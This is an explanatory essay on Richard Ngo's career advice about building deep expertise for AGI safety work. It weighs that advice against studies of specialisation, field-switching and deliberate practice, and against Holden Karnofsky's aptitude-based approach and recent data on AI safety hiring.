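# Richard Ngo's advice on building deep expertise for a career in AGI safety

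## What has Richard Ngo advised about building expertise?

Richard Ngo is an AI safety researcher who has published career advice since 2019. On expertise, he says that people have most of their impact by becoming very good in a field that suits them, and that the payoff often comes years after they start. His later advice is for people who want to work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. AGI safety includes technical and governance work to prevent catastrophic harm from such systems. The technical work is mostly called alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Governance deals with the laws, treaties and company rules around these systems.

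Ngo grew up in Vietnam and New Zealand, studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford, and took a master's in machine learning at Cambridge. After an internship at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, he spent two years as a research engineer on the safety team at DeepMind, the London AI lab. He left to start a PhD in the philosophy of machine learning at Cambridge, but dropped it after about a year, in 2021, when OpenAI offered him a job on its governance team. He described these moves in a December 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Later, on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold, he described his role at OpenAI as that of a futurist. He has since resigned from OpenAI, and according to MATS's profile *Richard Ngo* he now works independently on multi-agent intelligence.

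Ngo has been an engineer, a philosopher and a governance researcher, and he wrote one post on careers from each position. The three posts don't all give the same advice.

### 2019: career capital first

Ngo wrote the first two posts for members of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on the best ways to do good. (He has since written that he has disengaged from it.) When he published *The career and the community* in March 2019, many graduates in the movement wanted jobs at its organisations. He thought most of them should instead spend the first few years of their careers, and potentially longer, building career capital, meaning the skills, networks, credentials, reputation and savings that make later work more effective.

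Ngo meant the whole list, and he worried that talk of a "skill gap" would lead people to neglect everything on it except skills. For example, he was excited about CSET, a Washington think tank on emerging technology, largely because its founder, Jason Matheny, and his team had excellent networks and credentials and understood US politics. These seemed to him as important as anything normally called a skill.

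He argued that most of this capital is easier to build outside the movement, because almost all of the best mentorship is there. A future researcher might look for a professor who supervises well and cares about doing so. Someone planning to work in operations might join a startup run by a successful serial entrepreneur. He said this period outside the movement could last a few years "or potentially even decades".

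Spending decades building expertise is less daunting than it sounds, because a person can commit to a few years at a time and continue only if things are going well. Ngo granted that nobody can sensibly tell a student to gamble a career on becoming a senior executive at the World Bank. But after a couple of years, the student should have a much better idea of whether the top is within reach and whether the field is worth staying in. If not, the student can try another field or take the new experience to an EA organisation.

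Ngo argued for a fairly loose kind of specialisation. He assumed that the most important skills transfer well between jobs, so that leading one team prepares a person to lead most others. He also thought that a PhD matters more for learning how to do good research in a field than for building expertise on a particular topic. This is close to what Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, later called an aptitude, a type of skill that people can build in many jobs and apply to many causes. When an 80,000 Hours staff member replied that targeted experience is usually better than broad experience, Ngo answered that he wasn't defending the broadest option, management consulting, and that a job at a top think tank would make a great first step.

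The advice Ngo most wanted to spread was to find the field that most fascinates you, provided that doing very well in it gives you high leverage. Even a superb family doctor can help only as many patients as the working day allows. Hans Rosling had the same medical background but, in Ngo's view, did far more good through research and public advocacy.

Ngo gave several caveats. He thought some people fit a job at an EA organisation so clearly, and learn so fast, that they should go straight into it. He also warned that some people build up career capital without ever using it. His argument depends on early work being worth much less than later work, which he said was an assumption.

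### 2021: fit decides how good you can get

Two years later, in *Lessons from my time in Effective Altruism*, Ngo (2021) described a few ways he had misjudged his own career. After reading about a talent gap in AI safety, he concluded that it would be very easy to get into the field. He felt disillusioned when people gave him what he now considers very reasonable advice, such as getting a PhD first. He did get in fairly easily, but the job didn't suit him.

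As a research engineer at DeepMind, Ngo implemented specific algorithms, debugged code and scaled up experiments. He had enjoyed studying machine learning but didn't find this detailed work very exciting, and he was significantly more productive at philosophical work on AI safety, even while DeepMind was paying him to do engineering. He concluded that he could not plausibly have been world-class as a research engineer or research scientist, though he hoped he could be as a philosopher. A machine learning PhD might have helped, but he suspected that he would have run into the same problem during it.

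This adds a point that the 2019 post didn't emphasize. Years of practice will make most people competent at most things, but Ngo thinks that whether they can reach the top depends on personal fit. He later defined this as a combination of what a person is really good at and what they really enjoy. He came to suspect that passion for a field is very important to doing world-class research in it.

Ngo drew this advice from his own career, and acknowledged in the comments that advice of this sort is "inherently overfitted to my experience". He described himself as unusually low in conscientiousness, so he may overrate how much passion matters to people who can make themselves do dull work. A commenter who had done a philosophy PhD drew nearly the opposite lesson from his own career. He had discovered, almost by accident, that he was suited to things he had never trained in, and thought he would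 have explored more if he had cared less about fit early on. The two accounts are compatible if people discover fit by trying things. Ngo did not regret the engineering job, and considered what he had learned at DeepMind valuable.

Ngo's advice about timing is milder in the 2021 post than in its predecessor, because he doesn't claim that working elsewhere first is better. He had been very keen to join an AI safety group straight after his degree. He now thought that, for most people finishing a degree with that aim, one or two years of research engineering elsewhere would have "similar expected value" to joining at once, because the learning curve is steep and supervising beginners takes a lot of effort.

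His own experience also counts against a long apprenticeship. During his master's, he began writing about the questions that interested him instead of only reading about them. He couldn't contribute much at first, but the habit became vital to his career, and he learned that the frontiers of knowledge are often much closer than he had thought. He wrote in *Lessons from my time in Effective Altruism* that the hard part is picking the right frontier.

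### 2023: a method for finding out

By May 2023 Ngo was at OpenAI, and people often asked him how to get into AGI safety. His *AGI safety career advice* (2023) starts with fit. He wrote that the difference between a great fit and a mediocre one far outweighs the other differences in impact between most pairs of jobs in the field. Most of the advice that follows is about how to find work that fits you and then become good at it.

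Ngo advised beginners to start with work that gives fast feedback, usually a concrete project rather than reading alone, and to watch how quickly they make progress. For those interested in technical alignment, he suggested Neel Nanda's guide to mechanistic interpretability (the study of how neural networks work internally) and then replicating published papers. Replication teaches a beginner to implement algorithms, debug experiments and interpret results. Once the replication works, the beginner can start doing research by trying to improve on the paper's technique. Ngo warned junior researchers against purely conceptual work, telling them to regard it as useless until somebody turns it into code or a theorem.

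With enough experience, you may start to find other people's work in the area baffling or exasperating, because they seem to overlook what matters or do the job poorly. Ngo took that as a sign of ability, because people base their sense of what is normal on what they can do themselves, so their own excellence seldom feels like excellence to them. He felt this way about the question of what the best argument is that AGI will be misaligned. Others feel it about a habit, such as going through all the obvious steps when nobody else bothers. The feeling isn't a reliable test, because a few top researchers who read his draft told him they had never had it, and a novice who has misunderstood a field can presumably feel just as frustrated.

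Ngo advised people with little research experience to make finding the best possible mentor their main priority. Alignment was short of mentors, and most of the best potential mentors were not yet working on it, so he recommended professors' labs and internships at AI companies. He added that a PhD supervisor should be excited about alignment-relevant work, because PhDs are long and he expected AGI, or AI that can replace human researchers, to arrive soon. He acknowledged that people occasionally do great work without a mentor.

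Ngo advised people who are good at something they don't enjoy to keep going until even a string of successes fails to excite them, and then probably to change direction. He expected this to be rare, because being good at something is often very enjoyable. He gave no similar advice for people who love the work but progress slowly, which seems at least as likely.

Ngo also thought that in such a young field, the most important qualifications for solving a problem are usually the ability to notice it and the willingness to try. A friend of his had worked at four top alignment organisations, each time in a job that didn't exist until she proposed it.

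### Governance: one topic, followed through

Ngo's most explicit advice on specialising comes in the part on governance research, where he told newcomers to "pick one relevant topic and try to become an expert on it". He listed 24 topics that he thought lacked a world expert on applying them to AGI. A third concern ways to monitor and verify the use of computing power, another third are security problems such as the theft of a model's weights, and the rest are mostly political and social questions, for instance how the US government could audit tech companies.

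The first item on the list is tamper-evident logging in GPUs, the chips used to train large AI models. The logs would record what a chip has been doing, and any alteration would leave a detectable trace. If countries agreed to limit dangerous training runs, such logs could help them check each other's compliance. A few months earlier, Ngo had described a related idea to 80,000 Hours, a chip that could provide proof that it had been idle for the past couple of months and so could not have been used in a forbidden run.

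A newcomer who picks this topic might first work out what existing chips record and how an owner could falsify it, then show the result to hardware engineers, who will quickly find the mistakes. Ngo strongly recommended writing as well as reading, so the newcomer would publish early. He also thought that people overrate analysis and underrate proposals, so a good first paper would probably specify what the log should contain, who may inspect it and what happens when a chip fails the check. He told people not to worry too much about political feasibility in early drafts.

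The work then extends to the global tracking of GPUs, the detection of data centres and on-site inspections, which are also on Ngo's list, because a log is of little use if nobody knows where the chips are. He recommends moving only after this to what he called strategy research, which covers questions with much wider implications, such as what kind of international agreement could hold. He considered it a bad plan to start there. Someone who follows this order first becomes a specialist, valued for depth in one field, and may later become a generalist, valued for skills that are useful across many fields. Ngo wrote that people needn't stick with their topic, and that his main point was to have something concrete to investigate.

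A commenter from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, replied that a colleague was already working on hardware mechanisms that touched on tamper-evident logging, so a newcomer would have had company and possibly a mentor. Ngo had told 80,000 Hours that hardware was not his background and that he wanted to hand such questions to people with far more expertise, so he was leaving at least the chip questions on his list to others.

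### How long does it take?

Ngo doesn't say in any of the three posts how many years it takes to become an expert. The figures he does give, six months in one place and decades in another, measure different things, so they don't contradict each other.

Starting useful work takes the least time. In *The career and the community*, Ngo guessed that a graduate needs between six months and two years in a first job before their contribution outweighs the supervision they need, though he called the guess very uninformed. In 2023 he told people from physics and mathematics that deep learning is a much shallower field than theirs. He said they could begin research with first-year undergraduate maths and learn the rest as they went, but would need to know how to code.

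Ngo thought it very plausible that a person with no background in AGI governance could, within six months, write a post or paper that went beyond what anyone already knew about one of his topics. He meant knowledge of how the topic bears on AGI governance, which hardly anyone had studied in 2023. Six months would not make anyone an authority on chip security itself, for example. He gave no example of someone who had written such a post or paper in that time, and no equivalent figure for alignment research.

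Ngo gave no timeline for becoming one of the best in a field. He called research heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people or projects account for most of the results. He thought this was even more true of alignment theory, where success seems to require exceptional mathematics, a deep understanding of machine learning theory and philosophical judgment. The "decades" mentioned in his 2019 post also refer to this level of expertise, and to senior people whose positions let them influence whole institutions. By his 2021 account, some people will never reach that level in the wrong field, however long they stay.

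Ngo does not say in any of the three posts that people underestimate how long expertise takes, though readers sometimes interpret his advice that way. In 2021 he wrote that it was important not to underestimate how far there is to go, but he meant how little the movement, and AI safety within it, yet understood of its own problems. His closest remark about individuals is in the 80,000 Hours interview, where he guessed that people underrate the returns to deep technical familiarity, because it sparks insights they could not have planned for. That remark doesn't cover how long the familiarity takes to acquire, but in the same conversation he observed that people often get most of the value of a thing out of its first year or so. Chris Barber, in *SWE/CS career guide*, quotes him telling talented people to find what most interests them and "just pursue that". He doesn't mention time in that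 quote either.

When Ngo corrected people's expectations about timing, he mostly told them they could start sooner than they thought. The support for spending a long time building expertise comes mainly from what he said in 2019 and from his claim that people do their most valuable work late in their careers.

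## Does the evidence support years of specialisation?

Ngo's case for expertise rests on three claims from different posts, though he never set it out as a formal argument. He claims that fit matters more than the other differences between most pairs of jobs in AGI safety, that research is heavy-tailed, and that early work is worth much less than later work. If all three are true, someone starting a career should care more about becoming excellent than about being useful straight away.

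Ngo gave figures only for the claim about early and late work, in *The career and the community*. He allowed six months to two years for a graduate to become useful. He also thought that people who came back to a job in effective altruism after building expertise elsewhere would, in many cases, plausibly be more than ten times as valuable as they would have been as new graduates. He said he was very uncertain about this, and he offered no data for either figure.

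He also added the caveat that early work may have been worth more a few years before, when there were more easy opportunities and the movement hadn't yet steered hundreds of people into its favoured areas. So the reward for waiting depends on how crowded a field is. His 2023 list of governance topics without a world expert describes a very uncrowded field. A newcomer who wrote the first good paper on one of those topics might have done some of the best work of their career in the first year.

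Even if all three claims hold, the case for staying in one field depends on skill transferring badly to others. Imagine a chemist whose work is now worth five times what it was when she graduated, and who suspects that AI safety would suit her better. If most of her skill carries over, her work in AI safety might start at four times its value at graduation and soon pass her old level. If hardly any does, she starts again at the level of a new graduate and needs years to get back to where she was.

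In 2019, Ngo advised people to learn outside the movement first. That advice relied on the opposite assumption, that the most important skills transfer fairly well. But the better skills transfer, the less people lose by leaving a field after five years, which weakens the case for spending twenty years in it.

### What happens when researchers change fields

The most direct evidence against easy transfer comes from a 2025 Nature study by Hill and colleagues. They measured how far each new piece of research departed from its author's earlier work and found that impact declines as that distance grows, which they call the pivot penalty. On this evidence, Ngo's assumption looks reasonable for short moves but too optimistic for long ones.

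In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer praised the working paper's data and broad applicability but thought it had under-explored the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also raised other possible explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. Timing matters a lot because someone's first paper in a new field may be poor and their tenth excellent, so a penalty on the next paper doesn't show that the move was a mistake over a whole career. Selection could also inflate the penalty if people tend to leave a field when their work is going badly.

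It is also unclear how much of the penalty applies to a young field. A physicist who moves into cancer research competes with people who have studied it for thirty years. Someone who began working on tamper-evident chip logging for AI treaties in 2023 had almost no such competitors, and nearly all potential competitors had also come from other fields.

Specialising does seem to bring attention. The ETH Board's *The days of the generalist are gone long live the specialist* describes a study of 30,000 biomedical researchers, in which specialists' articles received 25% more citations than generalists' articles, and 75% more early in a career. But the study covered only people who had published at least 100 articles over 30 years. It left out anyone who specialised in a dead end and quit after ten papers, so it doesn't measure how risky it is for a student to specialise. Gaétan de Rassenfosse,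 one of the study's authors, attributes the result to specialists raising their profile within their community, which is different from doing better research.

### Specialists and generalists after the Soviet collapse

People choose how narrowly to work, so differences between specialists and generalists may only reflect what kind of person chooses each. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019), in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, partly avoided this problem by using the collapse of the Soviet Union as a natural experiment. Soviet mathematicians had made more progress in some subfields than in others, but their government had prevented them from publishing abroad. When the restrictions ended, many unfamiliar results reached other mathematicians almost at once. For example, Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet researchers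 had already done a lot of work on similar problems.

The researchers followed 6,358 non-Soviet mathematicians from 1980 to 2000. They counted as specialists those who had published in only one of 33 subfields before the collapse. For everyone else they calculated a score for breadth:

breadth = 1 − √(sum of the squared shares of a person's papers in each subfield)

Generalists were the people in the top tenth, with scores above 0.290. A mathematician with half of their papers in one subfield and half in another scores 1 − √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.293, and just qualifies. Many of these "generalists" may have had two or three specialities within pure mathematics, and Ngo would presumably call them specialists.

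Counting each paper once plus once more for every citation, specialists' output fell by about 22% relative to generalists' after 1989 in the subfields that the Soviet results affected less. In the most affected subfields, it rose by a little over 40% relative to generalists', a gain of about 83% when measured against the change in the less affected subfields. Much of that 83% came from generalists doing worse. Generalists' output in the most affected subfields fell 37% relative to that of generalists elsewhere, while specialists' output there rose only 16% relative to that of other specialists.

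Teodoridis and colleagues found similar results when they matched specialists with generalists who had similar publication records before the collapse. The pattern also held in Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians, so new rivals for jobs probably don't explain it. Competition for collaborators might explain part of it, because specialists in the fast-moving subfields became much more sought after.

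AI moves quickly, so this study is probably the best evidence that deep expertise helps in AGI safety. But its result carries over only if new developments add to what specialists already know, as the Soviet theorems did. The researchers warn that specialists may have no advantage when a discovery overturns a field's foundations, and they make no strong claim that their result generalises. A better tool for inspecting neural networks should give an advantage to people who know the existing ones, but a new way of building AI systems might make much of that knowledge useless. The study also doesn't test how long people should stay in a field, because it compares more specialised mathematicians with less specialised ones, not people who left with people who stayed.

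The same data give some support to Ngo's view that research is heavy-tailed. On average, a mathematician in the sample wrote about one paper in the top 5% by citations over the 21 years, but many wrote none and others wrote several. A heavy tail makes it very valuable to be one of the best, but it also means that most people who follow Ngo's advice and spend years specialising won't reach that level.

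### The slow start of the very best

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviews 19 datasets covering 34,839 top performers, including scientists, composers, athletes and chess players. It mostly compares the very best with people just below them, such as Nobel laureates with scientists who had won national awards but no Nobel. The laureates had moderately more experience of other disciplines and pursuits. The gap was 0.58 standard deviations, which means roughly seven in ten laureates would have more of this experience than the average national prizewinner.

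They had also progressed more slowly at first, by 0.41 standard deviations. The evidence includes a comparison of 45 German laureates with 307 winners of Germany's highest science award. The laureates were less likely to have had a scholarship as students and took longer to get their first professorship.

Güllich and colleagues suggest one explanation: people who try several disciplines are more likely to find one that suits them. This is close to what happened to Ngo at DeepMind. An 80,000 Hours employee similarly commented on *The career and the community* that it hadn't been obvious what they would find interesting until they tried it. But Güllich and colleagues didn't measure fit, and they offer this explanation as a hypothesis for others to test. They also suggest that varied experience makes people better learners, and that it protects them from burnout or from getting stuck in a field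 they no longer enjoy.

These findings complicate Ngo's 2023 advice to judge fit by how quickly you progress. Fast progress is still a very good sign. Athletes who reach international junior championships are 49 times as likely as other athletes to reach senior ones. But fewer than 1% of athletes reach those junior championships, and more than 70% of those who compete internationally as adults were not among them. So slow progress early on is only weak evidence that someone is in the wrong field.

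This evidence also has a selection problem. Güllich and colleagues argue that neither limited variation among elite performers nor the tendency of extreme scores to become less extreme would explain why early and peak performance are negatively related at the top. But the way people enter the elite might explain it. Suppose committees give national awards partly for early brilliance and partly for later achievement. Winners who lacked early brilliance must then have achieved more later to win. Among winners, a slow start would therefore go with greater later achievement even if it didn't cause it.

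The laureates also made their names in mature sciences, and their outside pursuits included music and crafts as well as other sciences. A student can conclude that a few years of exploring probably won't ruin a research career, but this is much weaker evidence about whether a chemist should leave chemistry at 35. A study of 20,040 scientists by Liu and colleagues, which the review also covers, is more relevant to the chemist. It found that runs of unusually high-impact work tended to follow several years of work in other disciplines. This is compatible with the pivot penalty if changing fields hurts a scientist's work at first and helps it later.

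### How much does practice explain?

Advice to spend years on a field also assumes that practice makes people much better at it. Psychologists have argued about how much it helps since 1993, when Anders Ericsson and two colleagues studied violinists at a music academy. By age 20, the best had done more than 10,000 hours of what Ericsson called deliberate practice, and the least accomplished group had done about 4,600.

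*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara et al., 2014) combined 88 studies with 11,135 participants. On average, accumulated practice explained 12% of the variance in performance (how much people differ). Macnamara et al. published a *Corrigendum* in 2018, and Ericsson later gave their overall figure as 14%. In the original analysis, practice explained 26% of the variance for games and 21% for music, but only 4% for education and less than 1% for professions. Professions are the closest match to research, but that last figure comes from seven results and 321 people, too few to support much of a conclusion. Practice also explained less in unpredictable activities, such as handling an aircraft emergency, and AI safety research is presumably one of the less predictable activities.

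These percentages describe how much of the difference between people practice explains, not how much a person benefits from practising. If every alignment researcher had put in the same number of hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, even if none of them could do the job without it.

Practice could look more important than it is because people who do well early on are often the ones who keep practising. Macnamara et al. quote the psychologist Robert Sternberg, who wrote, "We stop doing what we do not do well". Inaccurate memories may also exaggerate the effect, because practice explained 20% of the variance in performance when researchers interviewed people about their past, but only 5% when they used logs kept at the time.

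Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, objected that the meta-analysis had included activities that aren't deliberate practice, such as competitions. In strict deliberate practice, a qualified teacher sets an individual goal, and the learner attempts it repeatedly with immediate feedback. When they kept only the studies that met their criteria, which also allowed purposeful practice without a teacher, the figure rose to 29%, or 61% after correcting for unreliable measurement. *The meta-analyses of deliberate practice underestimate the effect size* makes a similar objection about studies that don't consider whether practice is individualised.

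Hambrick and Macnamara (2018), in *More confusion about deliberate practice*, wrote that practice is important, but less so than Ericsson had argued. *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* adds that practice helped explain differences among club and regional athletes but didn't reliably separate national athletes from Olympians. If research is like sport, practice gets people to a good standard and something else, perhaps personal fit, determines who goes further.

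For someone planning a career, the definition of practice probably matters more than the percentage. Ericsson and Harwell use the term "naïve practice" for doing a job as its demands arise, so ten years in a field needn't include much deliberate practice. Deliberate practice in the strict sense is hard to find in AGI safety, because it requires teachers with well-tested methods, and the field is young and short of mentors. Replicating a published paper, as Ngo recommends to beginners, comes closer than most work because the learner has a known result to aim at and can keep trying until they reproduce it.

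### Do people misjudge how long expertise takes?

None of these studies compared how long beginners expected to need with how long they took, so they can't show that people underestimate the time. They do show that any single figure is a poor guide. The best-known figure is the 10,000-hour rule, which Malcolm Gladwell popularised from Ericsson's work on violinists. Ericsson and Harwell reject the idea that 10,000 is a magic number, and mention an estimate of about 25,000 hours for winning an international piano competition.

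Individuals differ just as widely. Macnamara et al. cite a study of chess masters whose deliberate practice ranged from slightly more than 3,000 hours to more than 23,000, or about three to 21 years at three hours a day.

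## How does this differ from aptitude-based and generalist advice?

Ngo tells people to look for a field that suits them, whereas Holden Karnofsky tells them to look for a kind of work. Karnofsky (2021) wrote *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* for people whose main aim is to improve the long-run future. Few jobs serve that aim directly, and which ones are open in a given year is largely a matter of luck. Someone who tries to get a job in AI policy and fails has learned little about what to do next. But almost anyone can find a job that involves managing projects, and can find out fairly soon whether they are good at it.

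So Karnofsky suggests choosing an aptitude, building it in almost any organisation that needs it, checking whether you are on track, and applying it to a cause later. He describes nine:

- organisation building, running and boosting, which includes management, operations, recruiting and finance
- political and bureaucratic work, which means rising to an influential position in a government or a body such as the World Bank
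- conceptual and empirical research on questions such as which causes deserve the most attention
- communicating important ideas to a particular audience
- entrepreneurship, in the sense of founding an organisation that could carry on without its founder
- community building
- software engineering
- information security
- academia

He acknowledges that the last two are hardly distinguishable from ordinary career paths.

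For organisation building, Karnofsky especially likes small, promising companies that are growing. A newcomer takes whatever role is open, helps with whatever the company needs, and so tries several kinds of work. Raises, promotions and performance reviews show how well they are doing. He thinks one of the best signs is that their closest colleagues are impressive and would give them a glowing reference. Early on, he cares more about whether they perform well than whether they believe in the company's mission. Once they have stopped improving quickly, the mission should count for more, and they might take the same skills to an AI safety organisation.

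Holden Karnofsky compared two project managers in a 2021 interview with Rob Wiblin, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*. One hopes to pick up the skills for a job at an effective altruist organisation, and the other wants to find out whether she is good at managing projects. Twenty years later, those organisations don't need project managers, but an AI lab needs a good manager for a job nobody had imagined. Karnofsky thought the second manager had asked the right question, because most people are wrong about where they will be in ten years. The first manager has presumably learned the same skills, though, so her plan hurt her only if it made her ignore signs that she was in the wrong job.

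### How it compares with Ngo's advice

In 2019 Ngo started from fascination with a high-leverage field, whereas Karnofsky starts from the work people do day to day. When people call him for career advice, Karnofsky asks what they have been good at and liked in the past, and which of the jobs they are considering would involve more of it. The two approaches can lead to different careers for someone who loves biology but is much better at running a lab than at designing experiments. Ngo's approach suggests a career in biology, while Karnofsky's suggests management, in biology or any other field.

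If she later decides that AI matters more than biology, most of her skill as a manager will still be useful. Someone who had spent five years on tamper-evident chip logs would lose more if governments gave up on limiting training runs, although they would keep their research habits and knowledge of hardware. Wiblin objected that aptitudes don't always carry over easily, because entering a field often requires contacts and familiarity with the problem. Karnofsky agreed for some jobs, such as advising on AI policy, which eventually requires AI expertise that takes a while to build. But he thought people could get up to speed very quickly in many areas, including AI. The pivot penalty that Hill and colleagues measured applies to researchers, so it is weak evidence about how managers fare when they change fields.

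Ngo's tests of progress, such as how quickly you improve, are also mostly ones you apply yourself, while Karnofsky relies more on outside judgement. In government, for example, he would ask how fast you are advancing by the institution's standards, which colleagues can probably tell you after a year. Outside judgement makes it harder to fool yourself, but an employer may reward habits that are useless elsewhere.

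Independent researchers don't get promotions, so Karnofsky gives them other milestones. They should be producing work regularly, which he expects many people to find hardest, and should feel that they have made several new and important points. Several people whose judgement they respect should agree, and they should be making contacts that could lead to funding or a job. He guessed that people with an excellent fit would mostly reach these milestones in a year of full-time work, or in two to three years at a day a week. Ngo's estimate of six months is for a lower bar, a first original contribution in governance, so the two estimates are fairly close.

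Ngo and Karnofsky agree almost completely on the importance of fit and excellence. Karnofsky thinks that differences between people within an aptitude probably matter much more than differences between aptitudes, and he advises people to "do what you'll succeed at". He also told 80,000 Hours that a person's yearly impact early on is usually "a rounding error" compared with their impact once they are really good at something. Ngo's 2019 post is based on the same assumption.

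Karnofsky calls specialisation powerful and generally advises against building several aptitudes at once early in a career. Someone who follows his advice could spend twenty years becoming an excellent manager, and would be a generalist only in that many organisations could use her skills.

Ngo and Karnofsky differ more on PhDs. In 2019, Ngo favoured them for future researchers, while Karnofsky is sceptical of advanced degrees unless someone is confident that they want a career that requires one. A commenter who posts as Linch estimated that more than 60% of the longtermists they knew with PhDs from top programmes regretted finishing them. This is one person's impression of people they know, but it is a reason to ask a programme's recent graduates about their experience before starting it.

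The main risk of Karnofsky's approach is that almost any job builds some aptitude. One reader said the post had probably harmed their plans because it led them to think they could more or less continue life as normal. They thought people should also work out what needs to happen in the world and aim at that directly.

### Should you start from the world's problems?

Michelle Hutchinson of 80,000 Hours had made a similar point to Ngo two years earlier, in the comments on *The career and the community*. She agreed that people should think about their impact over decades, and that the vast majority of the most impactful jobs are outside effective altruist organisations. But she thought career capital is most useful when it is relevant to a pressing problem. Her example was Jason Matheny, whose network and credentials were in national security, intelligence and US policy. She argued that if he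 had spent those years in management consulting or corporate law, he would have been generally impressive but could not have founded CSET.

When comparing two jobs, her team sometimes asked which would leave a person further along in a priority path after five to ten years. In their experience, the answer was more often the job that built narrow career capital. She was also not keen on starting from what fascinates you. She would first ask which problems most need solving and what is holding back progress on them, and only then which of the tasks that would help appeals to you.

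Ngo tells people elsewhere to become experts on one topic, but here he defended the broader option. He replied that the community had tailored its advice too closely to the jobs it thought were important at the time, and that list soon changed. He claimed that if the community had been more modest five years earlier, more of its members would have had general career capital, and more would have been in politics, which had since become a priority. He wanted it to encourage a wider range of jobs by default, partly to offset the social pressure towards a few of them. He acknowledged that this would have downsides and had no strong opinion on whether they outweighed the benefits.

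Later events give some support to Hutchinson. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said on its podcast in 2026 that there had been good reason to start working on AI in 2015 or 2016. According to 80,000 Hours, people who did so are now often very senior in the main nonprofits, safety teams and governments, and Todd almost wishes he had joined them. But Todd was talking about the problem that turned out to matter most. The example of someone who had built equally narrow career capital around a problem that later stopped being a priority would support Ngo.

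### Does stressing fit cut exploration short?

Some commenters on *Lessons from my time in Effective Altruism* worried that thinking about fit too early would stop people from exploring. The philosopher who wished he had explored more explained that he objected only to how he had interpreted the advice about fit when he was younger. He had taken it as a reason to stay with what he was trained in. Another commenter asked whether Ngo's engineering job had been a sensible experiment, since Ngo already knew that philosophy suited him but not whether engineering would.

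Ngo didn't regret the job, but he answered that he was worried about what would have happened if he had been less lucky. If he had been able to commit to a machine learning PhD instead, he might have done so despite his doubts about fit, and it would probably have gone badly.

This answer suggests that how long an experiment takes matters more than whether to experiment. An economist in the same thread had started a PhD to find out whether academic research suited them, and found that it didn't. They hated leading their own projects, and four or five years was a very long time to feel that way. They weren't sure the PhD had been a mistake, because their job in the tech industry requires either the degree or long experience. But if they were starting again, they would look for ways to "fail early".

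Interest can also develop after someone starts. Todd gives the example of Jess Whittlestone, who was most interested in philosophy of mind as a student at Oxford but didn't see how to have a big impact with it. She moved into evidence-based policy, then AI ethics, and became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Todd says she now finds the work very interesting. What fascinated her as a student would have been a poor guide, though Todd chose her success story for a careers book, so it shows only that this can happen.

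### Steady excellence or intense work at the right moment?

Linch, the commenter who mentioned PhD regrets, also doubted that long preparation was the best way to be useful in an emergency. They thought a lot of outstanding success came from short periods of very intense work. Early cryptocurrency traders had dropped everything to take a rare opportunity, and amateur forecasters had often done better than established experts during the pandemic. Linch also had the impression that fairly junior people were doing much of the most important work in AI safety. If so, it might be better to practise by throwing yourself into smaller emergencies than to spend 5 to 20 years becoming world-class at something hard.

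Karnofsky agreed that people can succeed with much less time in a new and neglected area, such as AI safety in 2021. He thought rising quickly to the top of such an area could be an excellent move early in a career. But he expected many of the best opportunities at a critical time to require years of preparation and go to people who were already senior in AI labs or governments, had run large projects, or had worked with large AI models for many years. He thought people had to be prepared to drop everything, but didn't need to practise doing it.

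Linch's examples are weaker evidence against long preparation than they first appear. Many of the successful cryptocurrency traders had already been great programmers or financial traders, as Linch pointed out, and the pandemic response also needed mRNA vaccines, which amateurs could not have made. The examples also leave out people who dropped everything for an opportunity that came to nothing. Still, they fit Ngo's view that a newcomer can reach the frontier of an unstudied governance topic within months. How much preparation helps seems to depend on how many well-prepared people are already in the field.

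### The demand for generalists

In 2023 Karnofsky published a table of useful jobs, *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, on his blog Cold Takes. He marked several of them as suitable for generalists:

- non-technical jobs at AI companies, which he said had major pros and cons
- government and think tanks, where having an impact would probably take a long time
- politics, for people with a clear view of which politicians to help
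- "meta" careers, which help other people learn about the issues and find useful work

Safety research required technical ability but not necessarily a background in AI. Security required either expertise or a willingness to start in a junior role. He also thought it was bad to rush into a job that was a mediocre fit, and better to build skills outside AI while waiting for a great fit.

Employers now report shortages in much of this generalist work. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Todd said that many organisations name operations, including management, accounting and hiring, as one of their biggest gaps, and that they also need people in communications and policy. He said it was very possible to get into these roles in a couple of months without a background in AI, but warned that many of the jobs are very competitive.

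For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), Todd and a colleague heard from 38 people running AI safety organisations. These leaders had trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Several said a short course or fellowship could teach someone with one to three years of relevant experience enough about AI for jobs outside technical research. One to three years of general policy experience also seemed to be plenty for a policy role. These figures are much closer to the one or two years Ngo suggested for engineers in 2021 than to the decades he mentioned in 2019.

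Topaz (2026), in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists*, blames the shortage of generalists on training. Programmes train thousands of people a year for technical and policy research, but generalists have no clear career path. Employers still advertise most for research skills. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers three years of AI safety listings on the 80,000 Hours job board. Research skills were among the main requirements in 43% of them and operations in 19% or somewhat less. Among 349 leadership jobs, however, 52% called for management and fewer than 9% for research. Job listings show which skills employers want but not how hard those skills are to find, and they probably miss many senior jobs that organisations fill privately.

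Yet generalists struggle to get hired. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, wrote that every new role seems to attract hundreds of applicants with top credentials, which doesn't look like a shortage. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) argues, partly from anecdotes, that many generalist jobs attract hundreds of applicants but almost none who meet the employer's expectations. For senior operations jobs, organisations usually want someone who is both experienced and committed to the mission, but they mostly find committed juniors or experienced people who don't share the mission.

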